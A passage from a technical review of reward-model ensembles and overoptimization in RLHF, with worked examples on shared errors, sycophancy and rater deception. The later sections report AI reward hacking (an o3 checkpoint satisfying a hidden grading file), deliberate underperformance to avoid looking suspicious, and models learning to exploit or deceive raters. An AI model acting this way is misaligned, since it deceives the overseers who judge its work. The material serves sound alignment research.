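Against this common opponent, the ensemble of three did no better than ordinary PPO. Its members had 3 billion parameters each, to make their total size comparable to that of the single 7-billion-parameter model behind AdvPO. Coste and colleagues instead compared an ensemble with a single model the size of one member. If memory is limited, one larger reward model may therefore work as well as three small ones. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from the reference answers, since ordinary PPO came much closer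 to AdvPO when it used them too.

### Ensembles for direct preference training

DPO has no separate reward model, but developers can build an ensemble of policies instead. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divide the preference data into equal parts and train one adapter on each. They then apply a correction that puts the members on a common scale, and weight each answer by its lowest probability under any member. If an answer has probabilities of 40%, 30% and 1% under three members, its weight is 1% before rescaling. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator uses almost the same rule.

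Generating text exactly from this combination involves drawing an answer from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the answer's weight in the combination divided by that member's probability for it. In the example, an answer drawn from the first member would have a 1 in 40 chance of acceptance. This takes longer the more the members disagree, so the large experiments applied the rule to one token at a time, which is faster but only approximate.

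Ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got clearly worse. The ensemble, which had three members for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for 7-billion-parameter models, improved and then levelled off. At its best, the Llama ensemble won 76.1% of comparisons with the original model, against 70.7% for χPO, the chi-squared method described earlier. For a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. χPO's guarantee assumes that the preference data come from the reference policy, but these data came from many different language models.

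With the two 7-billion-parameter models, adding more members than necessary lowered performance because each member had less data to learn from. The theory behind the method covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and it requires many more members than the experiments used. For 100 prompts with 100 possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 59 members. The method also does not produce a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training rather than an intermediate one.

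### The cost of pessimism

Ensemble members can disagree about an answer because it is an exploit, or because it is good in a way that was rare in the training comparisons. Suppose an unusual answer deserves a score of 2.0, and the five members give it 4.0, 0.2, 3.6, 0.4 and 1.8. The mean is correct, but the minimum is 0.2 and the variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 0.76, so both rules would choose the ordinary sound answer from the earlier example, which is half as good.

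With λ = 0.1, the unusual answer's variance-penalized score would be 1.75, and the exploit's would be 0.84, still below the sound answer's. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well in their experiments. But no value of λ can separate a brilliant answer from an exploit if both receive the same five scores.

Penalizing each answer separately can make training too cautious, because it amounts to assuming that all the scores are wrong in the worst direction at once, even if no single reward function could be wrong in all those ways. AdvPO instead looks for one set of weights that is bad for the policy's answers on average, which Zhang and colleagues prove is less pessimistic. They still added the reference answers to keep AdvPO from being too cautious.

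In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize each answer in best-of-n sampling according to how unusual it is. They argue that keeping the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original, as one chi-squared method does, rules out better answers that are only slightly unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's typical answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward. The error is small for familiar kinds of answer and large for strange ones. They trained the network only on grade-school mathematics, but also tested it on two harder sets of problems. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers with 512 draws.

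| Choice based on | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On grade-school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the decline, and the best accuracy at any number of draws rose from 79.3% to 82.6%. On the harder problems, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, more because the reward model did so badly there than because familiarity is a good guide. Some of the penalty's gain may also come from formatting. Among 1,000 answers to one question, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. Because the small network's prediction error is higher for unfamiliar answers, a correct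 solution that used an unfamiliar method would also lose points.

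## Why do ensembles fail when their members share errors?

If every ensemble member overrates an exploit by the same amount, their mean and minimum scores are both too high, and a variance penalty has no disagreement to penalize. An ensemble's protection therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, as well as on how many members it has.

### The effective number of members

Suppose that member j's error on an answer is

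eⱼ = c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and uⱼ is the member's individual error. Both vary from answer to answer, average zero and are independent of each other. If each member's total error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores of J members leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by J, so

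variance of the mean error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The number of independent members that would do as well as the correlated ones is therefore

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent members. As the ensemble size J grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 no ensemble is equivalent to more than 2 independent members.

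| Correlation between errors | Five members count as | Twenty members count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the typical error by 23%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. Correlation between their scores does no harm in itself, because two accurate reward models both track quality and so give similar scores.

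### Shared error under best-of-n

Best-of-n makes the remaining error worse, because the answer with the highest mean score is likely to be one that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. For normally distributed errors, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

σ × √(2 × log n / effective number).

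This leaves out any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, since it cannot affect the choice between them. The table gives the limit for σ = 1.

| Ensemble | 16 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.35 | 3.72 |
| Five members, correlation 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| Five independent members | 1.05 | 1.66 |

A single reward model reaches a limit of 2.35 with 16 draws. An ensemble of five reaches it with about 100 draws if its members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and would need about a million if the errors were independent. If one model reaches a given limit at n draws, an ensemble reaches it at n raised to the power of its effective number of members.

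The chosen answer may also be worse than the best candidate. Because the chosen answer had the higher mean score, the loss in quality is at most the difference between the ensemble's errors on the two answers, so its limit is twice the one above. Both limits are loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the ensemble overrated the chosen answer by at most 56% of the first limit, and the loss in quality was at most 12% of the second.

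The proof requires errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that cause catastrophic Goodhart. It does cover searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors behave the same way regardless of what the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble.

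### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement between members measures only their individual errors. Its average, as the variance of their scores on an answer, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

which adds up to σ² with the variance of the mean error. For five members with σ = 1, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the variance of the mean error from 0.6 to 0.92 and reduces the disagreement from 0.4 to 0.08. A developer who watched only the disagreement would think that the ensemble had become more reliable.

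Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores would help. Suppose every member gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1. Those scores may be correct. But A may instead deserve 1 and B 3, in which case every member overrates A by 2 and underrates B by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so any number computed from them is also identical. The same argument applies to any shared error that varies between answers. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs either assumptions about how the errors arise or a measure of quality from outside the ensemble.

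If a developer estimates each member's error by subtracting a noisy outside signal from its score, the same noise enters every estimate and looks exactly like shared error. In one simulation, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625, but measuring it against a signal with a noise variance of 1 gave 1.626.

Two outside signals can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error, e. If the signals have errors η₁ and η₂, the ensemble's measured errors against them are e − η₁ and e − η₂. The average product of these measured errors equals the average of e², because the other terms average to zero. In the simulation, this average product was 0.623.

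Independent signals are hard to find for the tasks that need learned approval. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models outside the ensemble, each from a different model family. The rankings these models gave to answers had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of signals, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge.

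### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested how useful ensembles are in practice, using five reward models and grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble chose one. The table gives the number of correct choices on 120 test problems.

| Rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
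| CARE, which infers shared error from assumptions about the scores' structure | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error correlations | 13 |

None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically reliable, but the five-member ensemble beat the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Perfect choices would have solved 44 problems, so every rule missed most of the available gain. The test is narrow because the language model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt.

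An earlier audit measured the ensembles against a separate reward model. Four members from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. This estimate counts the separate reward model's own noise as error the members share, so the true effective number may be somewhat higher. Going from one member to four reduced the overrating of chosen answers by 33% for one language model and 46% for another, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%.

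The researchers also tried to certify a limit on the ensemble's error. Their method estimates the variance from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using two outside signals, and adds a safety margin for the limited sample. With 80 pairs, the margin was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. Every limit came out as large as the scoring scale allowed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

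### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested which differences between members matter. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each of the five with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news stories accurately.

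The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the accuracies of the largest ones had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Their differences appeared when the researchers optimized against them. When each model picked the best of 16 summaries, two of these models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

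The scores of best-of-64 choices show how shared pretraining hides errors. Reward models gave their own choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models built on the same pretrained model gave those choices an average of 2.63, and those built on different pretrained models gave them 2.35. The reward models with shared pretraining therefore detected less than half as much overscoring as the others.

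Each ensemble combined five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The results below are for best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, using the largest reward models and the mean of the members' scores. The win rate is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
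| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was worst with single reward models and mildest with ensembles whose members had different pretraining, but no kind of ensemble eliminated it. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the evaluation score was about −0.4 for single models and for both kinds of ensemble. Cutting the weight to 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78 for single models, −1.31 for ensembles with different fine-tuning and −0.82 for ensembles with different pretraining.

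Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons and looked for exploits in the answers, report results less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who relied on a gold model's labels.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which the trained policies' answers had drifted far from the comparisons, even with the more varied ensembles.

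- In dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the comparisons. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members on their own.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter when the policy trained for accuracy.
- The same news summaries left out numbers, which makes a factual mistake less likely but also makes the summary less useful.

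On the news task, ensembles brought only small gains, and pretraining the reward models differently had little effect. The researchers suspect this is because writing short summaries is a simple way to score well on accuracy, one that policies could find with any of the reward models.

Members can agree about such answers because they learn the same trend from the comparisons, which don't show where it ends. In the Reddit comparisons, raters' preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. As an invented example, suppose five reward models learn that each extra ten words adds 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 or 0.22 points, and that this is roughly right up to 50 words, the length of the longest summary in the comparisons. They give a 50-word summary between 0.9 and 1.1 points. If the policy writes 400 words, their scores range from 7.2 to 8.8. The mean is 8.0, the minimum is 7.2,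 and the variance-penalized score with λ = 0.5 is 7.84, so every rule gives a much higher score to a summary that raters would reject.

The five scores spread out as the summary gets longer, but much less than the true error grows. Earlier research found the same pattern in ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates were useful near the boundary between classes but too low far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly account for an answer's distance from the comparisons.

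### Where shared errors come from

Researchers already suspected before these experiments that common pretraining caused ensemble members to share errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned every member of their ensembles from one pretrained model, giving each a different random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. They used the members' disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare next. After 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

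To find out why, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on a sample of its labels, so they could measure the ensembles' errors exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement among members and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. Training each member on a different half of the data made no significant difference.

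If ensemble members share much of their error, adding more members only gives a more precise estimate of the error they don't share. This would be a problem for Gleave and Irving's suggestion that ensembles with thousands of members might do well enough. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that pretraining members differently helps, although their five pretrained models still learned from samples of the same body of web text.

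Ensemble members can also share errors because they learn from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their reward models for a given task on the same data, including the larger model they used as the evaluator. When they instead evaluated with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, they found more overoptimization. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble can therefore miss the ensemble's mistakes.

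The comparisons explain the trend towards longer summaries but not the trend towards lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, so the raters showed no simple preference for them. The reward models may have associated lists with some other feature that raters liked, or the association may have come from pretraining.

Reward models trained on the same raters' judgments share errors, because a model that predicts those judgments accurately also predicts the raters' mistakes. Neither new pretraining nor more comparisons from the same people can remove these errors. Adding members to an ensemble does not remove a bias that they all share, whatever its source, and this is how Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

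### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether an ensemble avoids shared errors when its models come from different companies, which train them separately. The ensemble had nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

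The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

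Some items are harder than others, which makes even unrelated models fail on the same ones. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The average correlation between models' errors fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the original correlation.

Using models from different companies barely helped. Models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company reduced the effective number to 1.93. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or sampling with more randomness left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it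 to 1.94 and lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%.

The test most like reward modelling used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The effective number there was 1.99. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single model on 95.5%. A developer would need correct labels to know which model was best. Weighting the votes by accuracy on labelled examples barely improved the result. Across the four datasets, the most successful stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent models would achieve.

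People's errors appeared more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. But the correct label was the majority view of the same people, so a misconception most of them shared would not have counted as an error.

Much larger samples of models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

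Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They subtract how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree from how often two models actually agree, then divide by the largest possible excess. A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent ones would. More capable models scored higher. If the trend has continued, building an ensemble from the strongest available models reduces the total error but increases the shared part of it.

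A judge can also share errors with the policy. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher ratings to models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's own, even after adjusting for accuracy. When a large Qwen model judged answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Choosing a reward model from the same family as the policy could therefore make the policy's habitual mistakes harder to detect.

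Correlations can be higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At the average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation may come from the questions, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

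### Training against four evaluators

Most of these studies measured errors on fixed questions, but a policy in training moves towards answers that its evaluators overrate. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. After each attempt, an evaluator answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training with an answer key.

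When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty phrases, such as a claim that the answer logically had to be correct. These apparently exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer "Yes".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy had found stock phrases that most of the evaluators rewarded highly. Since the rewards were logarithms of probabilities, the average already gave extra weight to low probabilities. A probability of 1% contributes −4.6, while one of 99% contributes −0.01. The experiment did not test using the minimum reward instead of the average. The minimum would have protected the policy's accuracy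 better only if at least one evaluator had consistently given the stock phrases a low reward.

Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked much better than adding evaluators. When 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training. At 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. The policy never saw these answers, so it could not distinguish the problems on which a wrong solution would be exposed.

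## Why do these defences do little against a policy that targets what raters believe?

Rentschler and Roberts stabilized training with correct answers from a mathematics answer key. Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no such key. Developers rely on raters instead, and raters can be wrong. The argument that ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping do little about this has four premises:

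1. Developers train reward models to predict which answers raters will approve of.
2. Raters approve of the answer they believe to be better, and some of their beliefs are false.
3. Each defence responds to one signal. An ensemble helps when its members disagree about approval, a KL penalty grows with distance from the reference policy, and early stopping waits for measured approval to fall.
4. Some falsehoods are believable to nearly all raters and already fairly common in the reference policy's answers, so they produce none of these signals.

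If all four premises hold, training can make such a falsehood common despite all three defences. The last premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on how many falsehoods fool nearly everyone and how often the reference policy already produces them.

### A falsehood that passes all three

In an invented example, a user asks whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Controlled trials have found no such effect, but many people believe there is one. The reference policy says no in 95% of its answers. In the other 5%, it says yes and gives a persuasive account of blood-sugar spikes. Most raters find the false answer convincing, so all five members of an ensemble score it one unit above the correct one. The KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.2.

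By the formula for the penalized optimum, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(1/0.2), or 148. The odds rise from 0.05/0.95 to 7.8, which is a share of 89%. The KL divergence is

0.887 × log(0.887/0.05) + 0.113 × log(0.113/0.95) = 2.55 − 0.24 = 2.31 nats.

This change adds a penalty of 0.2 × 2.31 = 0.46 but raises the average score by 0.84, so the training objective increases by 0.38. The ensemble does not help, because its members agree exactly.

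Early stopping does not help either, because approval rises throughout training. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the trained policy's answers to the reference policy's in 69% of comparisons, even though the share of correct answers has fallen from 95% to 11%.

A KL divergence of 2.31 nats would not look alarming, since by the standard formula it is about that of best-of-26 sampling. If only one prompt in fifty invites a falsehood like this and the policy's other answers stay the same, the average over all prompts is only 0.05 nats. A larger β would help, but it would also limit honest improvements. Keeping the false answer below 10% would require a β of about 1.34, and at that weight the odds of an honest improvement worth one unit of reward would only about double.

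Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the policy has any representation of its raters.

### Where the error lies and how training finds it

Exploits differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The error can lie in the automatic score or in the raters' judgement. Training can find either kind of error by blind selection, or the policy can find it by modelling the person or system that judges its answers.

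| | Blind selection | Targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the automatic score | Summaries grow too long because reward models overrate length | A coding model adds a useless pattern because the grading script checks for it |
| Error in the raters | Answers agree with users' mistakes more often because raters liked such answers | A model predicts that raters will reject a true answer and gives a false one |

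The coding example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved partway through training, found a hidden grading file and inserted unrelated text-processing code to satisfy it. The researchers chose the transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The model targeted a program, which has no beliefs, but the method would be the same with a human judge.

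Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that later models would be powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy. They cautioned that their overoptimization curves may then stop holding, perhaps through an abrupt change in behaviour. If so, a stopping point calculated from the curves' coefficients a and b would be unreliable.

As they acknowledge, the curves also leave out errors in the labels. In the sugar example, a gold reward model that reproduced the raters' preferences would also favour the false answer. Proxy and gold reward would rise together, so the gold curve would have no peak to mark where to stop optimizing.

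### Blind selection finds rater errors too

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Their explanation does not require the policy to know anything about raters. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user's mistake. At the penalized optimum, that share changes by

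p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. The sugar example gives 0.05 × 0.95 × (148.4 − 1)/8.37 = 0.84, which is the rise from 5% to 89%.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose instead that every honest answer about sugar scores 1, while 99% of the false answers score 0 and the other 1% are so persuasive that they score 3. Raters now prefer honesty in a large majority of comparisons. At β = 1, training reduces the false share from 5% to about 2%. At β = 0.2, it raises the false share to 92%, and almost all of those answers are the very persuasive ones. Blind selection can therefore favour the most persuasive false answers even when raters reject most falsehoods.

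Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Drawing more answers in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment does not show whether the raters or the reward models were at fault, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters prefer answers that match a user's beliefs.

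Raters can also be wrong because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. The assistant can keep a command's error messages out of the log. If the log does not mention a package, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation. When the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

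Scepticism causes a different problem in another example, where a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who suspects that no message means the assistant did nothing will reward it for printing a long, detailed log, even though they would rather not read one.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever partial observation leads RLHF to the wrong policy. Call the value that raters infer from what they see the apparent value. For any policy,

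average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy with the highest apparent value has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy with the highest true value, unless one of them is best by both measures. The overestimate minus the underestimate must therefore be larger for the first policy. This means that raters either overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which it calls overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

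"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on raters. The policies in the experiments came from a standard planning algorithm that had no model of the rater, so it selected them without aiming to deceive. An ensemble would not help, because with enough comparisons every member would learn the same values, based on how good the behaviour appears to raters.

Including the rater's beliefs in the reward learning could help. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew, and it produced the truly best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the case that still failed, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices could not show how bad suppressing them was. With real people, the developer would also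 need to know what each rater believes.

### What does targeting add?

Blind selection reinforces particular kinds of answer that did well in training, but a policy that predicts raters' beliefs can apply the same method to new questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a method using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second model, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening in the vault.

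The reporter could be a "direct translator", which puts the prediction model's information into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake in a way the camera cannot show, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on every question that people can judge correctly, so training on those questions favours neither. If people mislabel even a few examples, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. In an invented example with 10,000 labels, 50 of them predictably wrong, the direct translator would lose reward on 50 questions and a perfect human simulator would lose none.

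In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about "robustly capable" models, which earn the highest possible training reward however circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model ends up giving the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a robustly capable model that does this.

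The second result matters for the three defences because an honest policy and one that simulates the evaluator give the same answers as long as the evaluator is right about everything. The two policies therefore have the same scores and KL divergence. However, no real model is robustly capable in this sense, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the simulator.

Targeting also lets a policy adapt its lies to what particular raters believe. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a powerful model that learns from human feedback on many tasks and comes to understand its own training and its raters' psychology. Cotra argues that it would learn to "play the training game", deliberately looking good to its raters and disregarding their intentions whenever that earned more reward. For example, if the Catholic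 Church had trained the model in the 1400s, it would have earned more reward by lying about the Earth's motion around the Sun than by telling the truth.

Cotra argues that honesty can even match this strategy only if training contains no situation in which the model could notice that deceit earns more reward. The argument assumes that training pushes a model most of the way to the highest reward. It also needs a reason why a model would represent its raters at all, because a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward, as Højmark and colleagues note.

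Their main experiment suggests that some models learn to represent whatever grades them. The researchers took a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. One set of documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

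The copy that learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. If the copies had followed the leadership instead, the difference would have been reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, not how models behave, and neither copy was rewarded for keeping or breaking promises. Blind selection could not have produced this change without new rewards. The experiment used an automatic grader and coding tasks, so it is indirect evidence about human raters.

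A policy that models its judges can also avoid answers that would look odd to them. Anyone who read the answers in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment would have noticed the stock phrases. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

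Even when a policy doesn't target what raters believe, a KL penalty steers selection away from text that the reference policy would seldom write. A policy that does target raters' beliefs can also anticipate checks outside the reward, such as a developer reading a sample of answers.

Targeting raters' beliefs may, however, leave evidence inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to detect a human simulator by looking for similarities with another model known to predict human behaviour. Ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping use only a policy's answers and their scores and probabilities, so they would miss this evidence.

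### An honest reference policy

One reply to the argument is that a KL penalty limits deceit equally whether or not the policy models its raters, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities of answers. How much this helps depends on how often the reference policy already gives the false answer. The table uses the same one-unit advantage for the false answer and the same β = 0.2.

| False answers from the reference policy | After training | KL divergence (nats) |
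|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 2.31 |
| 1% | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.51 |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 0.0006 |

This protects against elaborate lies that the reference policy would almost never tell. Honest answers remain in the majority only if the reference policy gives the false one less than about once in 150 answers. That limit becomes much stricter as the lie becomes more persuasive. With a two-unit advantage, a falsehood that makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's answers rises to 96%.

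Shapira and colleagues similarly note that amplification almost disappears when the reference policy is confident, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. This also holds when the policy is confidently wrong, and the KL penalty then helps to keep it wrong.

The reply is weakest against popular misconceptions. Reference policies learn largely from human writing, and people write what they believe, so the reference policy probably already repeats the falsehoods that fool raters. Resetting the reference policy during training also removes much of the protection. In the sugar example, a second round that started from the trained policy would raise the false share from 89% to 99.9%.

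### Raters who know different things

Another reply is that raters do not all share false beliefs, and an ensemble can use their differences. Suppose a developer trains four reward models on parents' comparisons and a fifth on paediatricians'. The parents' models score the false answer about sugar one unit above the honest one, and the paediatricians' model scores it two units below. The table shows the results at β = 0.2, starting from 5%.

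| Reward | False answer's advantage | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the five models | −2 | Almost none |
| Variance-penalized score, λ = 0.5 | −0.32 | 1% |
| Mean of the five models | 0.4 | 28% |
| One model trained on everyone's comparisons | 0.44 | 32% |

The last row assumes that parents supply 80% of the comparisons. If the developer trained all five members on that mixture, each would learn an advantage of about 0.44, and the ensemble would show no disagreement. Differences in what raters know therefore produce useful disagreement only if the developer keeps the groups' comparisons separate. Ensembles that change only the random seed train every member on the same comparisons.

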